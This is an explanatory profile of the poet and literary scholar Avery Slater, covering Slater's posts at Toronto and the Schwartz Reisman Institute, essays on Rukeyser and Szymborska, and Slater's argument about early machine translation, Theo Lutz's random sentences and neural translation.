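# Avery Slater: poet and scholar of machine language at the University of Toronto

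## Who is Avery Slater, and what posts has Slater held?

Avery Slater is a poet and literary scholar who teaches English at the University of Toronto and studies how ideas about language have changed since computers began to process it. Poetry scholars can contribute to discussions of artificial intelligence because machines now translate, converse and write, and poets and critics had theories of those activities long before engineers automated them. Slater is also a research lead at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which studies the social effects of AI.

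### From Cornell to Toronto

At the time of The Kenyon Review's online author's note, *Avery Slater*, Slater was completing a doctorate in poetry and film at Cornell University and had already placed poems in several other magazines. Cornell awarded the doctorate, in English, in 2014, the date given on the University of Pennsylvania's Wolf Humanities Center fellow's page, *Avery Slater*. Slater also held a fellowship at Cornell's Society for the Humanities, which is listed without a date in *Avery Slater*, a biography on the site of the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy. None of these biographies includes the dissertation title or any earlier degree.

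From 2014 to 2016, Slater held a Presidential Excellence Postdoctoral Fellowship in the English department of the University of Texas at Austin. Slater taught world literature, technology studies and ecocriticism, the study of how literature treats the natural world.

Slater held a second fellowship in 2016–17, funded by the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, at the Penn Humanities Forum (now the Wolf Humanities Center). The Forum's theme that year was translation. Slater proposed to compare poets' translations of poems with engineers' attempts in the same decades to build machines that could translate anything, and to examine how poetic language "uniquely diverges from or disrupts a purely computable linguistic theory". Slater planned to include the results in a first book, *Apparatus Poetica* (now *Apparatus Poetics*), on mid-twentieth-century poets and the new technologies of language.

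The Forum already listed Slater as an assistant professor of English at Toronto, so the Toronto post dates from that academic year at the latest. Slater was still an assistant professor when Jankovic (2024), in *A possible future for expanding cognition*, reported on a public lecture in April 2024. The Munk School and the University of Toronto Mississauga's departmental page, *Avery Slater*, now list Slater as an associate professor, a rank that usually comes with a permanent appointment at Canadian universities. Neither gives the year of the promotion. The Munk School's biography mentions the research lead's post, which began in 2025–26, but the page has plainly been updated in pieces (an article due in summer 2022 is still "forthcoming"), so it doesn't help narrow down the date of the promotion.

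University sources also differ on Slater's department. In 2023 the university's news office placed Slater in the English department of the Faculty of Arts and Science, which is downtown. Current pages list Slater in English and Drama at the Mississauga campus, in the western suburbs. Toronto professors often belong to both an undergraduate department on one campus and a graduate department shared by all three campuses, so the different listings don't necessarily mean that Slater moved.

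Slater's courses at Mississauga follow the research. Some are typical for a specialist in twentieth-century American literature, covering a survey of American literature, contemporary poetry, and recent literary theory. Others cover ecology and technology in world literature, or language and the human. Two pair artificial intelligence with critical theory, the tradition of philosophical and social criticism that literature departments use to question other fields' assumptions.

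### The Schwartz Reisman Institute

Most of Slater's public activity on AI has taken place through the Schwartz Reisman Institute. The institute was founded with a $100 million gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, the largest donation the university had ever received, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019). In announcing the gift, the University of Toronto said that part of the money would go towards a large building for AI scientists, biomedical researchers and start-up companies, and part towards the institute, which would examine the ethical and social side of what they make. The first director was Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and management.

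The Institute has since grown into a network of more than 180 researchers from over 65 departments and faculties, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Our Community*. Its leadership leans towards computer science. The Institute's *Who We Are* names its director as David Lie, a computer security specialist, and its strategic advisor as Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the programs behind current AI. The two holders of its endowed chairs, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced systems from causing serious harm. Grosse is also on the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic. Slater is the only one of the eight research leads from a literature department.

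Slater's first appointment at the Schwartz Reisman Institute was a faculty fellowship for 2023–25. The institute chose four faculty fellows that year, and the other three were a psychologist, a chemical engineer and an information scientist. The fellowship supported Slater's book on poets and language technology. This is a rather unusual project for such an institute to fund, since the book's main subjects wrote their poems decades before computers could converse fluently.

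The fellowship also gave Slater a role in the Institute's annual conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Schedule* (2023) lists Slater as moderator of the final session, "AI and creativity", on the afternoon of 22 June 2023, and the University of Toronto's *Researchers explore shifting AI landscape at Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference* (2023) reports that Slater led it. The organisers wanted the panel to ask how people should think about creativity, human or otherwise, after the latest advances in AI, and how new technologies affect ideas of the self, language, expression and art. The speakers were Polly Denny, a British poet and former national slam champion, and N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who has long written about science and technology.

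The Varsity, the university's student newspaper, published the fuller account of the two speakers' remarks. Denny had tried a neural network trained on all of Denny's own poetry. It produced pages of verse in seconds, which Denny described as a very quick route to imposter syndrome, but most of the verse needed rewriting, and about 150 pages were reduced to five. Denny objected that the program assembles an aggregate of what it calculates the user wants, whereas poetry has other aims and draws on a life in the world. Hayles discussed whether such programs think. Hayles defined cognition as the interpretation of information in a context, and by that definition language models are capable of cognition because they interpret the world through text, even though they have no awareness of themselves.

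These are Denny's and Hayles's opinions. The university's report includes none of Slater's, and *The Varsity* does not mention Slater, so neither account shows whether the moderator agreed with either speaker.

In March 2024, Slater introduced a sold-out lecture by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and talked with him on stage afterwards. The Institute and the English department had invited Chiang, who is best known for "Story of Your Life", the source of the film *Arrival*. As Jankovic reported, Chiang treated writing as a technology that people had to invent, and later refinements such as spaces between words made the structure of language visible on the page. Chiang then wondered whether computers might one day lead to another invention that would extend thought as much as writing had. Slater put the matter in terms of cyborgs, beings that are part organism and part machine, and asked,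 "Have we been cyborgs for a long time now, unawares?" The question makes sense if writing is a technology, since anyone who reads and writes already thinks with the help of a device.

In 2025 the Schwartz Reisman Institute made Slater a research lead. Slater and the psychologist Michael Inzlicht were the two new appointments for 2025–26, alongside six renewals, according to the Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*. Research leads help set the direction of the Institute's research and run public events and projects of their own. Slater planned to hold a 2026 symposium on AI, play and gamification (the use of game devices such as points and levels in other activities), and conversations with authors and public intellectuals about the social future of AI. The Institute also announced Slater as moderator of a 2025 seminar, *The power of discussion*,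 at which the Toronto researcher Anastasia Kuzminykh was to speak about the design of conversations with AI systems, including people's tendency to rely on these systems too much and the systems' tendency to flatter users.

It is unclear whether the symposium took place. The Institute's public calendar, on the page for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Platform Extractivism*, covers events from October 2025 to December 2026 and has no entry for it. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because it may have been held under another title, by invitation, or listed on another department's calendar. In late November 2026, after the academic year had ended, the Schwartz Reisman Institute still listed Slater as a research lead, with interests in machine learning and creativity, AI and gamification, AI's social future and the public impact of technology.

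Slater also holds two roles outside Toronto, according to the biography that the Institute published for the Chiang lecture, *Ted Chiang thoughts on being a cyborg*. Slater sits on the executive committee of the digital humanities forum of the Modern Language Association, the main professional body for scholars of language and literature in North America. Digital humanities uses computing to study literature, history and the arts, and also studies computing with the methods of those subjects. Slater is also on the editorial board of "Studies in the Lyric", a book series from the Dutch academic publisher Brill. A lyric here is a short poem, usually in a single voice.

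### What the official description means

The Munk School describes Slater's subject as "the re-conceptualization of human and nonhuman forms of language" after the rise of information and computational technologies. Slater studies how people's idea of language has changed since machines became able to process it. "Nonhuman" refers mainly to machines, since Slater explained it as "artificial, machinic" in the Penn proposal. It may also include the natural world, because the word appears in the title of a Mississauga course on ecological poetry.

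The book narrows this to poets of the mid-twentieth century. They inherited the theories of the modernists, the experimental writers of the previous decades, about how a poem comes into being. In Slater's account, they revised those theories in response to the computer and the sciences that grew up around it.

Poetics is the theory of how poems are made and how they work. Someone doing poetics studies what rhyme or a line break can do in any poem, rather than interpreting a particular sonnet.

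Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Early systems relied on dictionaries and grammatical rules that people wrote by hand, while later ones extract patterns from large collections of text and existing translations.

Information theory is the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published in 1948. Shannon measured a message by its probability and ignored its meaning. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and the roll of a die about 2.6. In English, the letter *u* after a *q* carries almost no information, because a reader could have guessed it. A line of verse carries the same amount of information as a line of gibberish with the same probability. This is convenient for an engineer designing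 a telephone line, but a scholar of poetry would understandably want to examine it more closely.

Cybernetics, named by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, is the postwar study of communication and control by feedback in animals and machines. A thermostat, the usual example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Wiener and others described a hand reaching for a glass in the same way, which gave them one vocabulary for living things and devices. The term appears in the title of Slater's article on chatbots, programs that converse with people in ordinary language, but not in the official description of Slater's research.

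A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write, it calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might follow the text so far, selects one, adds it to the end, and repeats. Companies usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Shannon tried something similar in 1948, composing strings of near-English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before. A current model can take account of many thousands of preceding words.

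## What has Slater published as a poet, and how did the study of poetry lead to computers?

### The poems

Slater's poems are harder to trace than the essays. The contributor's note at The Kenyon Review, which dates from Slater's time as a doctoral student, lists recent poems in *Literary Imagination*, *Cambridge Literary Review* and *Antioch Review*, but gives no titles or dates. Any poems in *Cambridge Literary Review* must have appeared after 2009, when the magazine began, and probably before 2014, when Slater finished at Cornell.

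No titles of individual poems or collections by Slater have been found. The Munk School's list of Slater's publications contains only criticism, but that doesn't rule out a book of poems, because academics often leave their creative work off university pages, particularly if a small press published it. The official biographies don't connect the poems with the research, so the poems may or may not be about machines.

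### Rukeyser and the dead of Hawks Nest

Slater's criticism shows more clearly how Slater came to computers, though it began with other subjects. Slater published three essays in 2014. One examined West German citizenship law through Rainer Werner Fassbinder's film about an immigrant worker, and another discussed a Polish poem about a small primate. The third, "American Afterlife", appeared in the journal *American Literature* and was the only one with technology in its title. It discusses "The Book of the Dead", a sequence of twenty poems by the American poet Muriel Rukeyser about an industrial disaster.

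Around 1930, the chemical company Union Carbide dug a tunnel about three miles long through a mountain at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, to bring river water to a power station. The rock was rich in silica, and silica dust scars the lungs. *Emancipation Through Modern Poetics* (Temprano, 2024) recounts that nearly 3,000 men worked on the tunnel. About 80 per cent were Black, and the Black workers often had to work where the dust was thickest. The House of Representatives heard in 1936 that 476 men had died. Fifty years later, the epidemiologist Martin Cherniack put the number at about 764. In two court cases, individual awards ranged from $30 to $1,500.

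Rukeyser went to West Virginia and interviewed survivors and their families, according to the Academy of American Poets' *U.S. 1 (featuring "The Book of the Dead")*, and published the sequence in 1938. Much of it is testimony, medical evidence and statistics that she cut into verse and set beside more traditional lyric passages.

Slater reads the sequence alongside the work of Walter Benjamin, a German critic who died in 1940 while fleeing the Nazis. In notes on the philosophy of history written that year, Benjamin gave the religious idea of a messiah a political use. He thought the memory of enslaved ancestors was a stronger motive for struggle than the usual one, a better life for one's grandchildren. He also thought each generation has a weak power to redeem what earlier ones suffered. On this view the past isn't over, because later people can still do it justice.

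Slater finds a similar attitude in Rukeyser. In the passages that Temprano quotes, Slater argues that both writers encourage solidarity "not with future generations but, rather, with the dead", and that Rukeyser writes as a prophet of an unredeemed past. Rukeyser's book came out two years before Benjamin wrote the notes, so the notes can't have influenced it. On this point, the comparison depends on the two writers having reached similar ideas separately.

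Rukeyser took a title from the Egyptian Book of the Dead, a collection of spells for getting a dead person safely through the underworld. Slater describes the collection as "designed to promote haunting". Rukeyser's poem "Absalom" shows what such haunting could mean at Hawks Nest. A mother describes how she discovered what was killing the tunnel workers, including her son. Then a voice modelled on the spells says, "I am born a second time", and the son comes back as someone to whom the living still owe something.

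Slater describes solidarity with the dead as a way of "imagining the afterlife from within the utopian impulses of the living". This is a claim about what living people hope for and may be moved to do. It doesn't depend on the poem repairing the past, so one can accept it and still object that the dead gain nothing from the poem and that their families needed money more.

It is less clear how technology comes into the redemption. Temprano's article, which appeared in an undergraduate journal at Berkeley, uses Slater's essay to support an argument about emancipation. Its quotations all come from the first half and concern death and justice, not machines. Rukeyser's sequence does suggest a connection between technology and redemption. In "The Dam", which the Poetry Foundation reprints as *from The Book of the Dead*, Rukeyser describes the river as a store of power that can rest and rise again,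 and writes that "Nothing is lost". This fits the conservation of energy, since the turbines convert the energy of the falling water into electricity. But the men who dug the tunnel could live on only if somebody remembered them. The poem therefore raises the moral question of whether the technology's benefits can ever make up for the people it killed.

Other critics have paired Rukeyser with Benjamin. *Salvaging the Symbol in Muriel Rukeyser's The Book of the Dead* treats Rukeyser as a salvager who recovers the miners' lost experiences and belongings, and connects the disaster to the European displacement of Native Americans. Slater focuses more on the obligation that remains after the evidence is recovered.

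### A talking animal and a machine made of words

The essay on the Polish poem is "Prepostrophe: Impossible Modes of Lyric Address and Wisława Szymborska's 'Tarsier'". Lyric address is the way a poem speaks to someone or something. Its most conspicuous form is apostrophe, in which the poet speaks to an absent person or to a thing that can't answer, as Shelley does to the west wind. The Cornell critic Jonathan Culler explains in *Theory of the Lyric* that this strange habit serves to draw readers' attention to the act of address itself. Readers are the poem's audience even though the wind is its addressee, and they notice the address because speaking to the wind has no ordinary use.

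Szymborska, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1996, reversed the arrangement in "Tarsier" by having the animal speak to human beings. The tarsier is small enough to sit on a fingertip, and it is warily polite, since people have so far found no use for its fur or meat. "Prepostrophe" seems to be Slater's own word, perhaps for an address that comes before the usual kind, or one spoken by whoever is usually addressed.

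The poem raises the problem of a nonhuman speaker, though nothing in the title concerns technology and the tarsier shouldn't be read as an early chatbot. Readers know that a tarsier can't compose verse and that Szymborska wrote the lines, yet they have little trouble following the "I" as the animal's. They can hear a speaker in a piece of language without believing that the speaker could have produced it. This matters for lyric poems, and it matters more once machines produce sentences that begin with "I".

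The *William Carlos Williams Review* published "Technology and the Rise of the Vernacular Object" in 2016. Williams was a New Jersey doctor who wrote about ordinary things in plain American speech. "Vernacular" usually describes the everyday language of a place, so "vernacular object" suggests that manufactured things can be common and local, as words are.

Williams also made one of the best-known comparisons between poetry and technology in 1944, when he called a poem "a small (or large) machine made of words" and said that, like any other machine, it should have no redundant part. Four years later Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, meaning that its statistical patterns determine roughly half of what a person writes. Williams wanted to cut what a poem didn't need, whereas an engineer can use redundancy to correct errors on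 a noisy line. It isn't clear from Slater's title whether the essay discusses Williams's remark, but the comparison shows that poets were describing their work in mechanical terms before computers could handle language. It also raises the question of what a poet learns from treating a poem as a made object with working parts.

### The Penn proposal

By 2016 Slater was interested in language itself as a technology. The research proposal on the Wolf Humanities Center's page starts from the claim that machine translation was based on theories of language that differed from those of poets and literary critics. Slater planned to find these differences by comparing poets with engineers, focusing on literary translation, where both groups had attempted what looked like the same task.

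The proposal contrasts poetic translation with "computable language". A problem is computable if a fixed procedure will solve it in a finite number of steps for every permitted input. Long division is an example, and a person can do it correctly without understanding why it works. A computable theory of translation would provide a similar procedure for sentences. Its rules would turn any Russian sentence, for example, into its English equivalent, with no need for a translator who understood either sentence.

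Slater gives no worked example, but Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow" can serve as one. Williams splits the word "wheelbarrow" across two lines, so a reader sees a red wheel before the barrow. The French word, *brouette*, doesn't divide into two everyday words. A translator can use the correct word and lose the break, split *brouette* at a meaningless point, or choose another object whose name divides more neatly. The choice depends on what the translator thinks the line break is for, so it can't be made with a dictionary alone, and two good translators may disagree.

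This supports Slater's suspicion that a theory of translation as the matching of equivalents leaves something out. But puns, advertising slogans and jokes cause the same trouble, so Slater's claim that poetic language departs from computable theory "uniquely" needs an argument for why poems differ from these. In the proposal, Slater also promises to explain the "conceptual singularity" of poetic translation, and so expected to find something singular before doing the comparison. Applicants for funding usually have to anticipate their results, but the singularity is still a hypothesis.

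A large language model can translate a poem into rhyming verse on request, without a rule that assigns each line one correct equivalent. This would be strong evidence against Slater if the claim were that no computer could produce a good translation of a poem. But the proposal is about theories, so it is fairer to read it as a historical claim that the engineers of the 1950s had a theory of language with no place for what poets cared about. Large language models don't contradict that claim, and they may even support it, since engineers made progress partly by giving up on handwritten rules. Slater took the subject further in an essay on machine translation published in 2018.

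### From *Apparatus Poetica* to *Apparatus Poetics*

Slater's planned first book was originally titled *Apparatus Poetica*, a play on *ars poetica* that replaces "art" with "apparatus." *Ars poetica* is Latin for "the art of poetry" and the traditional name for a poem or treatise about how to write. The book's title later became *Apparatus Poetics*.

The book's argument concerns what Slater calls modernist theories of poetic process. The official descriptions don't specify which theories, but T. S. Eliot proposed a famous one in 1919. He compared the poet's mind to a piece of platinum that makes two gases combine but remains unchanged itself. On this account, a poem is less an expression of the poet's personality than the product of a reaction in the poet's mind. Computers can combine words without having a personality, so a poet writing in 1955 could have taken them as confirmation of Eliot's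 view or as a reason to abandon it.

Neither the Penn page nor the Munk School's biography mentions a poet in connection with the book, so it isn't clear which poets Slater chose. Rukeyser is a plausible candidate because she wrote a biography of Willard Gibbs, the physicist whose statistical methods Wiener treated as a foundation for cybernetics. It is also unclear whether the book grew out of Slater's dissertation, as first books by literary scholars often do.

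Describing the book at Penn in 2016, Slater listed the new language technologies as computation, machine translation and information theory. The Munk School's description, most of which seems to date from about 2022, adds artificial intelligence. That field got its name in the mid-1950s, so it belongs in a study of mid-century poets, but the addition also suggests that Slater had come to see the book as part of the history of present-day AI.

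In 2016 Slater expected to finish the book during the year at Penn. The Munk School still calls it a "book project" and names no publisher, and Slater had a fellowship to work on it as late as 2023–25. The Mississauga department's page doesn't mention it. There is no sign that it has been published, though it could have a publishing contract that hasn't been announced. For now, readers have to piece together its argument from the proposal and Slater's separate essays. The Penn page also announced *Theory at the Millennium*, a volume on the future of critical theory that Slater was editing with the literary scholar Marc Redfield for Northwestern University Press. The Munk School's selective list doesn't include it.

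### Ecology, trauma and living matter

While the book remained unfinished, Slater published much on other subjects. Judging by their titles, only five of the fifteen publications that the Munk School lists are about computers or digital media. Several, like the Rukeyser essay, are about water and damaged places. A 2021 chapter deals with pipelines, Indigenous water rights and "fossil" water, which collected underground thousands of years ago and is replaced by rain slowly or not at all. Another discusses the poems that the Nigerian writer Niyi Osundare wrote after surviving the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. An essay in *New Literary History* connects ecology with trauma in Primo Levi's memoir of the journey home from Auschwitz, and brings in Chernobyl, where the nuclear accident happened more than twenty years after Levi's book came out. Slater has also written on bioart and biopoetry,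 which use living material as a medium, and on autopoiesis, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for the way a living cell continually produces its own parts. The chapter on autopoiesis includes Cervantes in its title, which fits the word's origin. Maturana said that it came to him after a conversation about Don Quixote's choice between a life of action (*praxis*) and a life of letters (*poiesis*). *Poiesis*, Greek for "making", is also the root of "poetry".

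## What does Slater argue about machine translation and computer-written poems?

Slater wrote the main essay on translation, *Crypto-Monolingualism*, during the fellowship year at Penn, and the online journal *Amodern* published it in 2018. *Crypto-Monolingualism* argues that the first people to plan computer translation treated every language as a coded version of one underlying language that a machine could compute. Slater calls this assumption crypto-monolingualism. "Crypto" refers to cryptography and perhaps also means "hidden", since machine translation appears to welcome every language. The essay also discusses programs that write poems. In Slater's view, these programs grew out of the translation research, and one of them responds to it.

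### Weaver's proposal

The comparison with code-breaking came from Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation and had directed mathematical research for the American war effort. In March 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about the amount of translation that UNESCO and a peaceful world would need. Weaver wrote that when he looked at a Russian article, he told himself it was "really written in English" but in strange symbols, and that he would now decode it. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their connotations too extensive, for mechanical translation to offer much hope.

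Weaver (1949) quoted this exchange in *Translation*, a memorandum that started much of the early research, and made four suggestions. A computer could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "fast" by examining a certain number of words on either side of it. It could also use whatever is logical in language, or apply the statistical methods of code-breakers. Weaver thought the most promising approach was to use features common to all languages. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting from separate towers, who would do better to go down to a shared basement, "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language", and come up in another tower.

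Slater quotes both the image of the Russian article and that of the basement, and treats them as a single outlook. In the first, English is the message and Russian is its disguise, whereas in the second, English is one more tower. Treating them as one still seems fair, because in both the meaning lies outside the foreign language, which is an obstacle to reaching it.

In 1955 Weaver wrote the foreword to a collection of essays on machine translation and described the researchers as builders of a "Tower of Anti-Babel". In Genesis, people who share one language build a tower towards heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech. Weaver hoped the new tower would lead part of the way back to the "simplicity and power" of the time when everyone shared one language.

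### Noise, enemies and transcription

Slater infers from these images that the engineers regarded idiom, ambiguity and figures of speech as noise that hid a simple message. Slater goes further by extending the historian Peter Galison's argument that wartime cybernetics was designed around a particular idea of the enemy. In Slater's account, language itself became an opponent that resisted decryption and concealed its patterns.

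Some people regarded the number of languages as a misfortune. Slater quotes the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, who complained in 1930 that the time Europe spent on translation was a kind of customs duty on ideas. Victor Yngve, a physicist who took up machine translation, described separate languages in 1964 as an expensive "luxury". The American government spent $20 million on machine translation at seventeen institutions between 1956 and 1965.

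There is better evidence that Weaver saw the multiplicity of languages as noise than that he saw it as an enemy. He complained that it impeded international understanding, but a person can want to remove an obstacle without thinking of it as hostile. He also admired translators. Lynne Bowker recounts in Circuit (2012) that Weaver collected 160 translations of *Alice in Wonderland* in 42 languages and wrote a book about the difficulties of translating its puns and parodies. Slater mentions neither the collection nor Wiener's refusal. Omitting the refusal is more awkward, because Slater traces Wiener's idea of language as code partly to Weaver's influence, and Wiener's objection in 1947 was close to one that a literary critic might have made. By 1954 Wiener was describing the human interest in language as an interest in coding and decoding, so Weaver may have influenced him eventually.

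Slater distinguishes translation from transcription, and the distinction doesn't depend on the military comparison. A telegraph operator who turns letters into dots and dashes transcribes them. Each letter has one equivalent, so the operator at the other end can recover the message exactly without understanding it. A translator writes a second text, from which nobody could recover the exact wording of the original. In Slater's terms, a translation places one language beside another, whereas in transcription one language does something *to* another. Slater objects that the engineers called their theory of transcription a theory of translation.

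Machine translation also involves a third language, the computer's own code, which affects the result. Two early researchers, Richard Richens and Andrew Booth, warned readers that their method couldn't leave names untranslated. The French city of Tours might come out as the plural of "turn" or "tower", and a Mr Kondo as Mr "near-wistaria".

Wiener thought that translation could lose information but never gain it. Slater replies that a translation always creates something new. Both can be right, because in Shannon's mathematics processing a message can't add information about the original, while a translation may contain a rhyme or association that the original lacked.

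### The poem as a limit

Slater also argues that engineers treated the poem as the limit of what their machines could do. Booth and William Locke, the editors of the 1955 collection, joked that a machine translation of poetry "might not be less intelligible than the original". When Shannon estimated how predictable printed English is, he reported poorer scores for poetry. The physicist Philip Morse, reviewing the collection, used a Japanese haiku as his example of something nobody was proposing to feed into a machine. Weaver promised that "Pushkin need not shudder", in a passage that Robert-Foley (2024) quotes in *Experimental Translation*.

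The poem was a standard example, but it wasn't necessarily the engineers' goal, as Slater suggests when she calls poetic form the "final frontier" of the Anti-Babel. Morse and Weaver mentioned poems to reassure critics about what machines would leave alone. Booth and Locke fit Slater's description better, since they expected that a machine with enough storage could construct rhymes and rhythms.

### Lutz's random sentences

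Slater's main example of a machine that wrote comes from Stuttgart. In July 1959 Theo Lutz, an electrical engineering student, programmed a Zuse Z22 computer to compose sentences at random, according to Bernhart, Krause and Hildenbrandt in *Re-enactment of the "Stochastic Texts" by Theo Lutz*. Histories of digital poetry often begin with Lutz, but Christopher Strachey's program for writing love letters was probably earlier, as Maurizio (2023) points out in *Rojas on Zuse's computers*, a post to an online discussion group.

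Lutz (1959) explained the method in *Stochastic texts*. He took sixteen nouns, and sixteen adjectives to serve as predicates, from Franz Kafka's novel *The Castle*. He added the quantifiers "a", "every", "no" and "not every", which show how many things a sentence is about. The program was equally likely to choose any item in a given list. It joined pairs of sentences with "and", "or" and "therefore" one time in eight each, and put a full stop between them the other five times.

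The program first generated a random number by performing arithmetic on the previous one and taking some digits from the result. It added a constant to get the memory address of a noun, such as *Blick* ("look"). The next memory cell contained a code for the noun's gender, here 0 for masculine. Another random number selected the quantifier "not every", and the gender code gave it the right ending, *nicht jeder*. The machine printed these words, followed by *ist* ("is"), and then drew the adjective *nah* ("near") and a full stop. A second round produced *kein Dorf ist spät*. In English, the two sentences are "Not every look is near" and "No village is late."

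The lists allow 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 different sentences. The four ways of joining two sentences allow 4 × 1,024² = 4,194,304 different pairs (Lutz's paper gives 4,174,304, which must be a slip). Each sentence has a probability of 1/1,024, so it carries 10 bits of information in Shannon's sense.

This helps to explain Lutz's remark, which Slater singles out, that in such a machine "unlikely combinations become more likely". People often say that a house is dark and hardly ever that a village is late, but the program gives both sentences the same chance. Lutz did not need a theory of poetry to get this effect. As Slater notes, he put no special emphasis on poetry, and the sentences seem to have become known as poems because they first appeared in a journal of experimental writing.

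In *The Castle*, a land surveyor known as K. arrives in a village to do a job and can't get the castle authorities to confirm it. He receives letters, telephone calls and rumours, and can't tell whether anyone means anything by them. Slater considers this already a novel about the mechanisation of messages. On this reading, Lutz's program recreates both the novel's mood and its problem, because nobody meant anything by the program's sentences. Slater calls the sentences an answer to Weaver, because a computer that was supposed to undo Babel had produced a new confusion. Slater also compares K. with present-day readers, who face advertisements written for search engines and false news written by chatbots.

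Lutz deserves some of the credit that Slater gives to the machine. He chose the words, and he printed 35 of about 50 pairs. Slater illustrates the mood with "late", "stranger", "old", "distant" and "dark", but the list also includes "good", "free", "new" and "open". The grammar better supports the resemblance. "Every stranger is near, therefore no stranger is old" has the form of an official ruling but no reason behind it, much like K.'s dealings with the castle.

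Lutz himself sided with Weaver. He mentioned translation programs as a precedent and hoped that philologists would stop distrusting machines. He proposed making the output less strange by storing a table of scores for how well each noun went with each adjective, and printing only combinations above a certain score. Another program could raise the scores of combinations that somebody found meaningful and lower the others, so that the machine would have "learned". Slater doesn't discuss this plan, which is closer to later language models than the random sentences are. If the sentences are an answer to Weaver, they are one that Lutz didn't want, and Slater allows for this by calling the answer ambivalent.

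### Enzensberger's machine and Slater's conclusion

The German poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger was more sceptical. In 1974 he wrote a proposal for a poetry vending machine that he didn't expect anyone to build. Slater explains that Enzensberger thought grammar was the easy part. "The house sleeps" and "the house spoon-feeds" are both grammatical, but only the first sounds like poetry. A poetry machine would therefore need a second set of rules that sometimes broke the grammatical ones, and the result could only be a compromise.

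Enzensberger calculated that his machine could produce 10³⁶ poems and would repeat one once in 5 × 10²⁹ years. Thirty-six slots with ten choices each would give that number of poems. He wanted to put the machine in an airport, where people are bored, attentive and ready to play. The town of Landsberg am Lech had it built for a poetry festival in 2000, and it is now in the museum of modern literature in Marbach.

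Slater ends with a prediction by Thomas Wolf, who wrote in 2012 that machine-made poetry would be like birdsong, pleasant in the background and hardly a form of human communication. Wolf also questioned whether poetry had ever been communication. Slater instead questions whether poetry was ever human, and suggests that a poem owes less to anyone's intention than to "an immanent property of language itself".

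This doesn't contradict Slater's criticism of engineers for taking people out of language. Slater objected that they reduced many languages to one code, and a person can hold that view without believing that poems express their authors. It is harder to tell whether the property belongs to language or to readers. Lutz's program contains almost nothing of how German works beyond one sentence pattern and some endings. If "no village is late" seems poetic, that may be mostly because readers insist on finding sense in it. Large language models support Slater's view better, since they learn from the patterns of language itself, although people with intentions wrote most of the text they learned from.

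### Did anyone build a decoder?

Mitchell, one of the editors of Slater's essay, has observed that most accounts of machine translation quote Weaver's sentence about decoding Russian, but it describes the early machines poorly. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, writes that researchers soon recognised the comparison as a fallacy because it confused deciphering a text with translating it. One of Weaver's own stories shows the difference. During the war a mathematician deciphered a coded message without knowing its language, and reported that he had apparently failed. He had recovered the original text, but it was in Turkish, which he couldn't read.

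The earliest proposals for machine translation involved only looking words up in a dictionary, according to Booth (1958). For a well-known demonstration in 1954, linguists at Georgetown University attached signs to words to mark rules of grammar and meaning (Chemical & Engineering News, 1954). Both methods assume that a machine can find equivalents without understanding them, but neither breaks a code, so they fit Slater's point about transcription better than the point about cryptography.

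Weaver's comparison later became more accurate. Statistical machine translation emerged from work at IBM around 1992, as Mitchell and Raley recount in *Translation–Machination*. IBM's method treated a French sentence *f* as an English sentence *e* that had passed through a noisy channel, so whatever made the sentence foreign counted as noise. The program searched for the *e* that maximised P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*), where the first term measures how plausible *e* is as English and the second how likely *e* is to turn into *f*. Slater's charge fits this formula better than it fits anything from the 1950s, although the essay doesn't discuss the formula.

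### Neural translation and large language models

Slater describes Google's neural translation, then new, as the next phase of crypto-monolingualism. Hoyt Long explains how such systems work in *Learning to Live with Machine Translation*. An encoder turns each word of the source sentence into numbers that depend on the words around it. A decoder predicts the translation one word at a time, using those numbers and the words it has already produced, while an attention mechanism determines which source words count most at each step. The system learns to do this from millions of sentences that people have translated. Weaver's suggestion to examine neighbouring words anticipated this method better than his remark about codes.

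His idea of a basement shared by all languages has partly come true as well. Long notes that a system can sometimes translate between two languages that were never paired in its training data, which suggests that it represents them in a partly shared form. But these representations come from human translations, and nobody has found a universal language in them. Slater quotes the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that language consists only of differences, and asks whether it could lead to a calculus. Something like one now exists, with words represented as numbers. In the standard example, which Robert-Foley gives, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" produces roughly the numbers for "queen".

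Long's experiments suggest that machines do not always erase differences. Long and a second reader checked two commercial systems' translations of the first hundred sentences of four Japanese works, and found errors in 49 to 91 per cent of the sentences, depending on the work, the system and the reader. One system translated the name of a traditional undergarment as "monkey crotch". But some literal renderings preserved more of the Japanese than the published translation did. For example, Google kept a reference to a form of picture storytelling for children, where the human translators wrote "postcard".

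Long also had Google translate about 290 recent works of fiction from Argentina, Germany and Japan into English. Long expected the translations to group by theme, but they still grouped mainly by original language. This is weaker evidence against Slater than it seems, because references to local subjects, such as Argentine generals and Japanese castles, would remain in almost any translation. Long also thinks the software may leave its own traces in the text.

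The two scholars differ most over what to do. Slater examines the ambitions behind the technology, while Long asks how people can use a translation they know is imperfect. Long answers that it can give scholars the gist of books that English-language publishers have ignored, and so direct them to the originals. Used this way, machine translation increases the number of languages a reader encounters.

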